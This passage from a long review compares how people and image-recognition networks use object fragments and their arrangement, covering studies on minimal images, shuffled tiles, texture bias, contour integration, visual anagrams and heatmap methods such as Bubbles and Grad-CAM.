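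For six of the photographs from the 2016 study, Srivastava and colleagues compared the locations of human minimal images and fragile network crops of the same size. Each photograph had on average 5.3 human minimal images and 13.4 fragile network crops, and their locations overlapped by less than 6 percent. The human minimal images were centered on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, while the fragile network crops contained mostly background.

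The low overlap is weaker evidence of different strategies than it seems, because the maps show where recognition is unstable rather than where the useful evidence lies. A network and a person might both use the eagle's head, but if the network needs slightly more of the neck, its fragile crops will be in different places. The background crops suggest a difference more strongly, since a network can learn to label objects from their surroundings. But a network's answer may also be unstable on a patch of sky because the patch contains little evidence for any label.

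### The smallest patch that is enough for a network

In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum asked how small a square patch can be and still allow a network to label an image. Their network divides an image into overlapping squares of a fixed size and scores each square separately for every category. It then chooses the category with the highest score from any square, so the label is decided by one patch. They trained 16 versions on images 32 pixels wide, with squares from 32 pixels wide down to 2.

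With 12-pixel patches, which cover 14 percent of the image, the network reached 50 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing among ten categories. But Fonaryov and Lindenbaum had made the task easier by replacing CIFAR-10's trucks, ships, horses and dogs with less similar categories, such as trees and people. They did this because small patches of cars and trucks were hard to tell apart, since both have wheels, and the network tended to predict one category and rarely the other. The size of the smallest sufficient patch depends on which other categories are included, as does a fragment's mutual information.

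For individual images, the network's confidence usually fell sharply between one patch size and the next. The largest such drop averaged 0.62 and exceeded 0.5 for 3,492 of the 5,000 test images. These drops came at different patch sizes in different images, so average accuracy declined smoothly. Averaging over many images is therefore another way a researcher can miss sharp drops in individual ones.

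Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also looked for patches more like human minimal images, in that the network recognized the patch but none of the nine versions trimmed by two pixels in each direction. They found about 21 per image after excluding near duplicates, and the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.64 from each patch to its best trimmed version. For the human minimal images of an airplane and a bird from the 2016 study, the average drop was only 0.11 and the largest was 0.30.

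They explain this by noting that telling ten categories apart is easier than naming an object without a list. A person may need to see a large piece of wing to be sure it belongs to an airplane, while the network may need only enough to exclude frogs and trees, so it could still recognize the reduced crop that people can't. This is plausible, but a small drop in confidence between the two crops can't confirm it, because confidence would also change little if the network failed on both.

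Fonaryov and Lindenbaum trained this network to find and use the best single patch. Their results therefore show what a network can learn from small patches when training forces it to, but they are much weaker evidence of what an ordinary classifier learns from whole images.

### The gap depends on who chose the crops

The results are more consistent than they first appear. The table lists each gap by who chose the crops and who had to recognize them.

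| Crops chosen by | Tested on | Average gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 | Funke and colleagues (for the 2016 study) |
| People | Programs of 2016 | 0.14 | Funke and colleagues (for the 2016 study) |
| People | Single-patch network | 0.11 | Fonaryov and Lindenbaum |
| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 | Funke and colleagues |
| Single-patch network | Single-patch network | 0.64 | Fonaryov and Lindenbaum |
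| ImageNet CNNs | ImageNet CNNs | 0.56 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| ImageNet CNNs | People | 0.15 | Srivastava and colleagues |

The gap is at least 0.56 when the same kind of viewer chose the crops and took the test, and at most 0.15 otherwise. The studies measured the gap in different ways and with steps of different sizes, so the exact values are not comparable. The pattern is still evidence against the idea that a sharp drop is special to human vision.

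The 2016 study also found that the programs of that time did poorly on crops that people recognize, and a larger gap on the programs' own crops doesn't change that. People also fail to recognize many patches that are enough for a network. Funke and colleagues say it would be absurd to conclude from this that people lack features critical for recognition, and they argue that the same caution should apply to networks. Each failure shows only that a person or a network can't use a particular crop that the other can.

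These experiments also tested only CNNs and earlier methods, and the original failures date from 2016. It is unclear whether vision transformers or vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, would fail on the same crops. Vision-language models would allow a fairer comparison in one respect, because they, like the people tested, can name an object without a fixed list of categories. The test would need new photographs, since the original ten and their crops have been public for years and could be in the training data.

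### Adding uninformative controls

The slightly reduced version of a minimal image is an imperfect control, although it comes from the same place, has nearly the same size and looks much the same. Researchers chose it because people couldn't recognize it, without measuring how much information it carries about the category. The last reduction may have removed that information, or it may have left most of it in a form that people can't use.

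Mutual information could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a minimal image of an eagle carries 0.20 bits about the object's class and its reduced version carries 0.02. Any good classifier that uses the crop should then do much worse on the reduced version. A classifier whose performance doesn't drop much may be responding to something else, such as the texture of the feathers or the color of the sky. If the reduced version instead carries 0.19 bits, a sharp drop in human recognition reflects the limits of human vision, and a network without that drop may be making better use of the pixels.

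Searches on networks also need a control for luck. A square crop 75 pixels wide fits into a 500-by-375-pixel photograph in more than 127,000 positions. Five random guesses from 1,000 categories include the right one 0.5 percent of the time, so random answers would produce more than 600 "correct" crops in that photograph. Neighboring crops usually get similar answers, so the lucky ones would come in clusters, but an exhaustive search would still find them. An experimenter can estimate how many to expect by searching the same photograph for a category that isn't there. If a network finds as many "teapot" crops as "eagle" crops in a picture of an eagle, the eagle crops are little evidence that it recognizes the eagle. People had to name the object without a list, so lucky guesses were a much smaller problem in the human search.

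A network can make such errors with high confidence. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found that their network sometimes gave very high confidence to small patches with no useful content. This happens because networks calculate confidence from the differences between category scores, whether or not any score is high. If a blank patch gets a score of 1 for "bird" and −3 for each of nine other categories, the confidence in "bird" is 86 percent. The researchers corrected for this by replacing the nine other scores with the highest scores that wrong categories typically reach across a whole image. If those are 2, the confidence in "bird" falls to 4 percent.

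To find out whether a network uses the same fragments as people, an experimenter should compare its accuracy on human minimal images with its accuracy on matched control fragments. If a network recognized 40 percent of the minimal images and 5 percent of the controls, it could use some of the same fragments as people, even if it were much less accurate than they are. The published comparisons report how much less accurate networks are than people on minimal images, and that difference can't show whether networks use any of the same fragments.

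Even a clear difference would concern only whether a crop is enough for recognition, not whether it is necessary. The 2016 study found about 15 minimal images per photograph on average, so covering one would probably make little difference to a person. The minimal-image experiments did not test whether covering one would affect a network.

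## Do networks use the arrangement of fragments as people do?

A single fragment or minimal crop leaves out most of the arrangement of an object's parts, so tests with them can't show whether a network uses that arrangement. A face classifier might simply detect eyes, a nose and a mouth anywhere in the image and add up the evidence. Rearranging the face should then not reduce its accuracy, whereas a classifier that uses the arrangement should do worse.

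This prediction holds only if shuffling leaves the fragments intact. Often it doesn't, which is partly why shuffling faces weakened the response of the detector that Ullman and colleagues built. Shuffling can also fail to reveal that a classifier normally uses the arrangement, because the classifier may still label a shuffled zebra correctly from its stripes alone.

### Silhouettes with their parts in the wrong place

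Researchers first looked for an effect of arrangement using black silhouettes, where only the outline shows the category. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested two early CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19. The networks could correctly classify some silhouettes but no outline drawings or glass figurines.

Baker and colleagues then altered silhouettes that the networks had labeled correctly. When they rearranged the parts of each object, which preserved much of the local outline, human accuracy fell to 28 percent, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they kept the overall shape but made its edge jagged, people had no trouble identifying the objects, but the networks failed to.

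This is how a network that relies on local fragments should behave, but the choice of silhouettes may exaggerate the result. The silhouettes that a network recognizes are probably those with a distinctive local detail, such as a beak, and these are the most likely to still be recognized after rearrangement. The jagged edge also adds many small corners that no training photograph had. The networks may have failed because of these corners, even if they had some information about the overall shape.

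Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, trained networks on a simpler task, telling squares from circles. The trained networks consistently classified large squares as circles when the sides consisted of small curves. They also classified circles as squares when the outline consisted of small corners. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 all behaved in much the same way. However, ordinary squares have both straight sides and a square layout, so the training favored neither cue. The networks relied on the local cue, but they might have learned the layout if the task had required it.

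*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on tasks that depend on a relation between parts. In one task, a network had to say whether a dot was inside or outside a closed figure. Retraining every layer brought accuracy to 74 percent, but accuracy was only about 66 percent on new kinds of figures. Follow-up tests indicated that even this modest success did not depend on whether the figure enclosed the dot. In another task, networks learned to judge whether two shapes were the same, but performed near chance on shapes they had not seen. People learned all the relations from a few examples and applied them to new figures. The experiments used only AlexNet and ResNet-50, so they provide little evidence about transformers.

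Nicholas Baker and James Elder made a smaller change to the silhouettes in 2022. They cut each one in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and joined the halves again. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) calls these stimuli "Frankensteins". The resulting image has no gap in the middle and keeps most of the right local features, but in the wrong relation to one another. Baker and Elder found that this impaired recognition in humans but not in the networks, and that changes to the networks' training and design did not make them sensitive to configuration.

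Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this method. If an object is symmetrical, flipping half of it changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in configuration. Silhouettes are also unlike the photographs the networks were trained on.

### Shuffled photographs

Networks do lose accuracy on cut-up photographs, which keep their color and texture. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, describe an experiment in which Keshvari and colleagues divided 640 photographs from eight ImageNet categories into grids of square tiles, from 4 by 4 up to 32 by 32. One version of each photograph had the tiles jumbled, one had every other tile replaced by gray, and one had both changes.

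Jumbling the tiles reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and of people by a similar amount. Replacing some tiles with gray reduced the network's accuracy even more, but reduced people's accuracy only a little. Keshvari and colleagues concluded that people, unlike the network, can use the global configuration that remains between the gray tiles.

The network's loss of accuracy on jumbled photographs looks like evidence that it uses configuration. But jumbling also does two other things:

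- It cuts fragments apart. In an image 224 pixels wide, a fragment 20 pixels wide at a random position has roughly a 40 percent chance of staying whole in a 4-by-4 grid, where the tiles are 56 pixels wide. In an 8-by-8 grid, the chance is about 10 percent, and in a 16-by-16 grid it is zero.
- It creates false edges. An 8-by-8 grid has 112 borders between neighboring tiles. After jumbling, sky may meet fur along a perfectly straight line, and the network's filters respond to that line as they would to the edge of a real object.

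A network that relies only on local fragments would therefore also lose accuracy on jumbled photographs, and would lose more as the tiles got smaller. To control for the false edges, an experimenter could put gray gaps between the tiles in both the intact and the jumbled photographs, so that both have the same artificial borders. Farahat and colleagues avoided cutting the image by shuffling features inside the network instead.

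The gray-tile result has a similar problem. Jain and colleagues found that covered squares can disrupt a CNN even when they hide little of importance, so VGG-16 may have failed on the gray tiles regardless of whether it can use configuration.

Yoshihara and colleagues repeated the test to see whether training on blurred photographs would help, since blur removes detail but leaves the coarse layout. They trained AlexNet on a mixture of sharp and blurred images from 16 categories. It became about as good as people at recognizing blurred objects, but did no better on the test with gray tiles. Evidently, a network can learn to recognize coarse patterns without getting better at filling in missing pieces of a picture.

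Burgert and colleagues divided photographs into 9 or 36 squares, shuffled the squares, and tested both people and networks on the resulting images. Twenty participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on shuffled images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer that learned to match images with written captions.

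| Viewer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, conventional training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% |

Shuffling nine squares of an image destroys most of the configuration, yet people lost only about 3 percent of their accuracy. Each square is about 75 pixels wide and often contains enough to identify the object, so people often didn't need the arrangement. A small loss on this test therefore doesn't show that a viewer can't use the arrangement, and the silhouette results suggest that people can.

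The conventionally trained ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy with 36 squares than with nine. Both versions scramble the whole object, so much of the difference probably comes from local damage, as the extra cuts divide fragments and add edges. This supports Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that such networks depend on local shape. They acknowledge that block-like artifacts may also affect the results, and that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling. The modern networks may therefore do better partly because they were trained on similar images.

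### The dispute over texture

The claim that CNNs rely on texture comes largely from an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. According to Doshi and colleagues, people classify about 95 percent of such images by shape, while a standard ResNet-50 classifies 70 to 80 percent by texture.

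Burgert and colleagues object that the elephant skin also covered the background, which gave the texture more area than the shape. The supposed texture also often included bits of the other object's outline. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

Doshi and colleagues provide evidence for the first of these objections. When they removed the texture from the background but kept it on the object, the networks' shape bias rose substantially. The increase was as large as the increase from training on images repainted in different artistic styles, a method researchers had used to make networks attend to shape.

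In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of the experiment. They put textures on 100 computer models of objects, photographed from 12 directions against a black background. They tested a ResNet-50 trained in three ways and two transformers, ViT and Swin. The table gives the average share of images that viewers classified correctly by each cue. Shading here includes the shadows one part of an object casts on another.

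| Viewer and image | By shape | By texture |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, outline only | 35% | 27% |
| Networks, with shading | 46% | 19% |
| People, outline only | 87% | 56% |

All five networks favored shape with shading, and all except Swin did without it. The tests differed in that each network gave one answer per image, while people were told to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. But the instructions alone can't explain people's 87 percent, since the networks' shape and texture answers total only about 62 percent.

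ViT seems to score low on shape more because of how it uses information about shape than because it lacks that information. When Cutler and colleagues retrained only its last layer on the shaded images, its accuracy on shape rose from 62 to about 98 percent. The test images showed the same 100 objects used in retraining, so the layer may partly have learned to recognize those particular objects.

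Older evidence for texture bias was also weaker than some summaries suggest. In their 2018 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 a set of 40 images, each with the texture of one object on the silhouette of another. The network's top answer matched the shape in five images, the texture in four, and neither in the other 31. A 2023 paper by Baker and colleagues nevertheless describes networks as having classified such images by texture.

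Networks use texture more than people do, but "CNNs rely on texture" now seems too strong as a general claim. Evidence against that claim doesn't show that CNNs are sensitive to the arrangement of fragments, because a network could use local shapes, such as an eye or the curve of a handle, regardless of their arrangement.

### Recognizing an object from scattered pieces of outline

A drawing of a pan made only of short, separated strokes contains no informative fragments, because no single stroke looks like part of a pan. To recognize the pan, a viewer has to combine strokes from across the object, which psychologists call contour integration. Such drawings test an ability that fragment-only tests leave out, and a network could fail at them and still be excellent at recognizing single fragments.

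In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Ben Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used 48 objects from 12 categories, including trucks, bananas and sewing machines. They placed small elements along each object's outline and kept between 12 and 100 percent of them. Half of the 50 participants saw short line segments that followed the direction of the outline, and the other half saw dots. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second.

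The researchers also tested 1,038 networks. For 621 of them, they could translate the networks' ImageNet labels into the 12 categories without further training. They also gave every network a new output layer and trained only that layer, using 120 similarly fragmented images for each condition. The table shows the accuracy that their published trend lines imply for three amounts of outline, with segments and dots combined. The lines for networks are based on the 528 that the researchers had not trained themselves. Guessing would give 8 percent accuracy.

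| Elements kept | People | Networks as trained | Networks with a new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Most networks could hardly do the task without a new output layer. With one, the average network matched people on the sparsest drawings but improved much less than people did as elements were added. The paper's introduction says that even with this adjustment, networks were barely above chance at 35 percent of the elements, but on the trend line they score about four times chance. Their weakness is therefore better described as a failure to benefit from more of the outline. Most of the networks recognized the complete contour drawings well, so the absence of color and texture cannot fully explain this weakness.

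People did much better with segments than with dots. The difference was 1.96 standard deviations for people, 1.55 for networks with a new output layer and 0.84 for networks as trained. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this advantage integration bias, because aligned segments are easier to join into a continuous line. But a segment also shows the direction of the outline at one point, which a dot does not, so a viewer could benefit without joining anything. Rotating each segment randomly in place would separate these explanations. The advantage should disappear if it comes from alignment.

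Accuracy on the fragmented objects rose strongly with the number of training images (correlation 0.81). It was less correlated with the amount of computation per image (0.33), and the type of network mattered less than either. Training sets ranged from about 5 billion images down to about 500, which the researchers used for some of their own networks. Networks trained on so few images probably recognize everything poorly, so the 0.81 correlation may exaggerate how much an already competent network would gain from more data. Integration bias also rose with training-set size (correlation 0.59).

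GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that accepts text and images, performed best of the models. It received the same instructions as the participants and no examples, and it did almost as well as they did. A small ResNet-18 also learned to use scattered elements when the researchers added fragmented images to its training, but it became slightly worse at recognizing ordinary color photographs.

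The same group later gave a less optimistic account in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), reporting that all the networks were far below human level on fragmented objects and that contour integration seemed unrelated to how well a network recognizes objects overall. The 2025 paper had found a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and ImageNet accuracy in 50 networks. But those networks were a small, deliberately varied selection, including 28 that the researchers had trained themselves, so the correlation is weak evidence that contour integration improves recognition in general. The near-human result with GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the 2026 claim that all the networks were far below human level, unless that claim covers only the 1,038 vision networks.

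### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues tested arrangement with visual anagrams, such as the wolf and the elephant made from the same 16 pieces. They made 72 pairs from nine animal categories. For each pair, an image generator started from noise and gradually refined one set of pieces toward both animals at once, so the edges of the pieces fit together in both arrangements and neither picture is a jumbled version of the other. This avoids most of the false edges that shuffling creates.

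A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. The share of pairs it gets right is its configural shape score:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures labeled correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

If a classifier that uses only the fragments and ignores their arrangement labels the 16 pieces "wolf", it gives that answer for both arrangements, getting one right and the other wrong. It could label half of all the pictures correctly and still score zero, because both answers in a pair must be right. Random guessing would score about 1 percent, since each guess has a one-in-nine chance of being right.

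The researchers tested 86 pretrained networks. These are some of the scores, with the networks' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs where the paper gives it:

| Network | Training | Configural shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labeled images | 17% | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Labeled images | 24% | 76% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61% | 84% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 78% | 75% |
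| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 78% | – |

SigLIP and the conventionally trained ViT have almost the same accuracy on photographs, but SigLIP solved 56 of the 72 pairs and the ViT solved only 17. Both are transformers of the same size, so self-attention alone doesn't make a network use the arrangement of fragments. The highest-ranked networks came close to the human score, and all were transformers trained with captions or on unlabeled images.

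More training data may explain part of this advantage, since such networks usually learn from far more images than ImageNet contains. But data alone is probably not enough, because Doshi and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-50 trained on about a billion images, and these were not among the highest scorers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the network's design and how much from its training task.

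Shape bias was a poor guide to the configural shape score. The correlation was 0.64, so each measure accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. Three methods that raise shape bias, including training on restyled images, had little or no effect on the configural shape score. One reason is that shape bias measures how often a network follows shape relative to texture. A network that follows shape in 20 images and texture in 60 has a shape bias of 25 percent. If it gets worse at texture and follows it in only 20 images, its shape bias rises to 50 percent, although it recognizes shapes no better.

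A network might be able to solve anagrams using only local evidence, because new fragments appear where two pieces meet, and these differ between the arrangements. Networks built to see only small patches, at most 33 pixels wide, scored near chance, so very small fragments at the seams are not enough. But each puzzle piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network could still use a medium-sized fragment that spans two neighboring pieces, such as an ear and the top of a head, without using the layout of the whole animal. Doshi and colleagues also mention rotating the pieces. If a piece is turned on its side in one of the pictures, a network may treat it as a different fragment.

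To find out how far apart the interacting parts were, the researchers restricted self-attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time. The anagram score fell sharply, especially in the middle layers, when each small patch could use information only from patches one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when each could use only patches farther away. The conventionally trained ViT depended less on distant patches. This is good evidence that DINOv2 combines information over a distance, but the distance need not be large. Two steps are 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so some of the necessary information could come from the same piece or the one beside it.

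A comparison of the networks' internal representations suggests that EVA-CLIP uses the arrangement of pieces more than ResNet-50 does. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures made from the same pieces had similar representations even when they showed different animals. By the final layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and pictures of the same animal had the most similar representations. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces were the most similar in every layer.

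### Which networks are still collectors of fragments?

Conventionally trained CNNs come closest to recognizing objects by their fragments alone, without using the arrangement. AlexNet and VGG-19 gave the same labels after Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of a silhouette, and ResNet-50's internal representations depend more on the pieces than on the animal they form. Even so, ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 anagrams, while a network that ignored arrangement would have solved none and random guessing would have solved about one. This shows that ResNet-50 makes some use of arrangement, at least over short distances.

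The one ViT trained only to label photographs scored 24 percent, which suggests that such transformers are not very different. Large transformers that learned from captions or unlabeled images clearly don't fit the description. GPT-4o's success with scattered outlines suggests that it doesn't either, although that experiment did not use anagrams.

It is harder to tell whether modern CNNs such as ConvNeXt use the arrangement of fragments. They tolerate shuffling well, which could mean that they rely only on the fragments or that they can use several kinds of evidence. The same ambiguity arises with CLIP ViT. It lost the least accuracy of any network when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the images, as expected of a network that relies only on fragments, but transformers trained on captions in a similar way were among the best at anagrams. People also do well on both tests.

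A network has to use the arrangement of the pieces to solve the anagrams, because the pieces fit two animals equally well. The pieces of an ordinary wolf photograph rarely fit another animal as well, so a network that solves most anagrams could still label the photograph from an ear and a patch of muzzle without checking where they are.

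## Do networks and people use the same fragments?

A person and a network could each recognize a car from a single fragment but need different fragments, perhaps the hood for the person and a wheel for the network. Fragment-only tests on both address whether they use fragments at all. To find out whether they use the same ones, an experimenter has to identify which fragments each can use and then compare the two sets. The searches for minimal crops already suggested that the sets differ.

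People may also differ in which fragments they use, so any comparison between networks and people needs a baseline for how much people overlap with each other. If two people share only half of their useful fragments, a network that shares half of its fragments with each of them differs from them no more than they differ from each other.

### Finding useful regions with random windows

The psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns developed a method called Bubbles, which finds useful regions without a prior guess about where they are. The experimenter covers a picture with a mask, opens small, soft-edged windows at random places, and asks the viewer to identify the object. This happens hundreds of times, with the windows in new places each time. The experimenter then gives every location a score:

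$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{correct trials that revealed the location}}{\text{all trials that revealed the location}}.$$

Suppose a viewer is right on 75 percent of all trials. If 100 trials revealed the windshield and the viewer was right on 90 of them, seeing the windshield probably helped. If 100 trials revealed the door and the viewer was right on 74, the door made no difference.

Bubbles needs only the viewer's answers, so it works the same way for people and networks. But it isn't a fragment-only test, because it shows several windows at once. A high score means that a location helps alongside whatever else is visible, and the viewer might still fail when shown that location alone.

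Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour (2017), in *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, used Bubbles to compare people with AlexNet and with an "ideal observer", a program that matches the visible pixels against stored pictures. Thirteen people learned to tell two similar sports cars apart, and nine others learned to tell one of those cars from a truck. Each vehicle appeared in 13 views that differed in position, size or rotation. Each masked picture stayed on the screen for 50 milliseconds, and the number of windows varied between 10 and 25 to keep accuracy near 75 percent.

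Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues called a location diagnostic if its score was higher than 95 percent of the scores from picking the same number of trials at random. The diagnostic regions overlapped little from person to person. On their overlap scale, 0 means no shared area and identical regions score at least 0.33. The average overlap between two people was 0.017 for the similar cars and 0.029 for the car and the truck. They conclude that people develop personal strategies.

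The maps may be too noisy to support this conclusion. The 95 percent threshold lets about 5 percent of locations pass by chance. If two people's diagnostic regions each covered a random 5 percent of the car, their overlap would be about 0.025, which is close to the reported values.

Each person's regions partly followed the car when it changed position or size, so the maps were not pure noise. The overlap between one person's maps was statistically significant in 12 percent of the pairs of views for the similar cars and 19 percent for the car and the truck, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. But it averaged only about 0.03, so in the truck experiment people agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with themselves from one view to the next. An experimenter could measure the noise by splitting one person's trials in half and making a map from each half. If those two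 maps also barely overlapped, low agreement between people would be little evidence that they use different regions.

The ideal observer and the two AlexNet layers the researchers analyzed were about as accurate as people, at 75 to 81 percent, but their maps did not match the human maps. Of 156 correlations between a model's map and the participants' pooled map, nine were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about eight.

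So the experiment found no sign that people and these models used the same regions. It is weaker evidence that they used different ones, because noise also lowers these correlations. To get AlexNet's choice between the cars, the researchers compared its internal response to each masked picture with its responses to 26 complete pictures and took the car in the closest match, rather than using the model's own output layer. The complete pictures included the same view of the car, so a match in screen position could help as much as a match in the car's parts. This may explain why the models' useful regions tended to stay in one place on the screen when the car moved, while people's regions moved with the car.

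### Do more accurate networks agree less with people?

Bubbles takes thousands of trials per person, so it can cover only a few objects. Asking people to point is much faster. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the ClickMe dataset, for which participants clicked on the regions of ImageNet photographs that they found informative for recognizing the object. Their clicks produced an importance map for each photograph.

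Researchers compare this map with the network's heatmap using a rank correlation, which is high when both maps rank the same locations near the top. They divide this by the correlation between different people's maps. If people's maps correlate at 0.5 with one another and the network's map correlates at 0.3 with theirs, the network scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the network's map matches people's maps as well as those maps match one another.

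Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that agreement with human maps fell as networks became more accurate on ImageNet. He also describes a training method, the neural harmonizer, that rewards a network both for correct labels and for a human-like heatmap. In outline, training minimizes

$$\text{label error} + \lambda \times \text{difference between the heatmap and the human map},$$

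where $\lambda$ sets how much the second term matters. Training on the human maps improved both agreement with people and accuracy.

The gain in accuracy is more informative than the gain in agreement, which the training directly targeted. It suggests that networks could have become more accurate without the earlier decline in agreement. However, a network might learn to produce a human-like heatmap without relying on the highlighted regions as people do. A fragment-only test could check this by measuring whether harmonizing a network improves its accuracy more on the regions people clicked than on matched controls.

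A similar decline appears in comparisons with the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that 111 networks, about 30 percent of those tested, matched human accuracy on ImageNet. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy matched neural activity better, but the most accurate networks were poor models of primate vision. Brain activity is only indirect evidence about fragments, because two viewers could use the same fragment and process it differently.

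In 2026, Chang Ortega and colleagues tested whether what a network is trained to do affects how closely it matches people. They trained 11 networks of the same design, varying the balance between learning to label images and learning what images in general look like. On ClickMe and five other comparisons with people, the best network was always trained on a mixture of the two goals, often in roughly equal parts.

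Neither extreme ever came first, which is weak evidence by itself because six peaks placed at random among 11 settings would all miss the two extremes about 30 percent of the time. The concentration of peaks near the middle is more persuasive. It suggests that the training goal can change how well a network's heatmap agrees with people, even when its design and training images stay the same.

### Why a highlighted region is only a hypothesis

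A click records what a person believes is useful, which may differ from what the person actually uses. A heatmap depends on both the network and the method that produced it. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, takes the activity of the last convolutional layer and treats each position there as a position in the photograph. But units in that layer can have receptive fields that cover most of the photograph, so a bright spot over an eye may come from a unit that also responds to the mouth.

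*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* gives three possible reasons why a human map and a heatmap disagree: the network uses unsuitable regions, the heatmap misrepresents the network, or people are wrong about which regions matter. To investigate, the researchers showed both people and a network only the selected regions.

The study used 60 photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes. In an earlier experiment, 25 people had classified the same photographs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and had outlined the regions they considered most relevant. Grad-CAM and a second method, XRAI, selected regions for a ResNet-152 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scenes. Each method kept 5 percent of the photograph visible and turned the rest black.

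The table gives the results for the 20 photographs of lighthouses and windmills.

| How the region was chosen | People's errors | Network's top five included the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Human drawing | 4.2% | 80% |
| Human gaze | 4.0% | 35% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% |

The two columns measure different tasks. People only had to decide whether a piece matched a given word, such as "lighthouse", so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For the network, five random guesses from 365 categories would include the right one about 1.4 percent of the time. The table can therefore show which regions worked best for people and for the network, but not which of the two did better overall.

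Drawings and gaze selected similar content, and people did equally well with both. The network recognized 16 of the 20 objects from the drawings but only 7 from the gaze regions. The researchers suspect it did worse on the gaze regions because they were scattered blobs. In an earlier study by Rong and colleagues, people's gaze concentrated on the one feature that distinguished two bird species, and a network needed less of the image when given those regions than when given regions chosen by explanation methods. The network's poor performance on the gaze regions therefore doesn't show that it didn't use those parts of the complete photographs.

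The network also did better with the regions people had drawn than with those that XRAI and Grad-CAM selected as most important to the network. The two methods' regions worked unequally well, even though both methods tried to explain the same decisions by the same network. A highlighted region is therefore only a hypothesis about what the network uses until an experimenter tests whether it is sufficient and necessary for the decision.

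Enlarging the XRAI regions of lighthouses and windmills lowered the network's accuracy, much as adding a few pixels made it label the ladybug an "eft". For rooms, the network failed on every 5 percent region but improved steadily as the regions grew. People judged those 5 percent regions well, with errors between 6 and 16 percent. The network may have needed more of the furniture to recognize a room, or the black surround may have disrupted its classification.

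In experiments with 1,150 participants, Fel tested heatmaps another way, by measuring whether they helped people predict a classifier's answers. One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. People trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for people trained without them. On a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had mislabeled, none of the six heatmap methods helped overall. Heatmaps can evidently show that a network uses a snowy background instead of the animal, but they are much less helpful for identifying which feature of the animal it uses.

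### When the description of one part includes the whole object

Some classifiers have built-in explanations. They divide a bird into regions such as the head and the wing, score each region for every species, and combine the scores. A user can see how much the head contributed to the label "cardinal". In a vision transformer, the head's score usually isn't the result of a fragment-only test, though it may look like one.

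After several layers of self-attention, the vector (list of numbers) that describes a patch on the head can also carry information about the wing, the tail and the background. Researchers call this leakage. A network has to combine information from different places to use an object's configuration, so leakage is a problem only when someone treats the vector as a description of the head alone.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much leakage occurs in pretrained transformers. They trained a simple classifier to predict attributes of a bird, such as the shape of its bill, from the vector of a single part. They then calculated part specificity:

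$$\text{part specificity}=\text{accuracy from the matching part}-\text{accuracy from the other parts}.$$

Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1. If the head's vector predicts the bill's shape with a score of 0.80 and the wing's vector predicts it with a score of 0.78, the specificity is only 0.02.

Natural correlations between parts, as well as leakage, could explain such a low value. A wing might predict the bill because species with a certain kind of wing usually have a certain kind of bill. To separate the two explanations, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the measurement with each part isolated from the first layer on, so that its vector could depend only on its own patches. This stops leakage but leaves the natural correlations intact.

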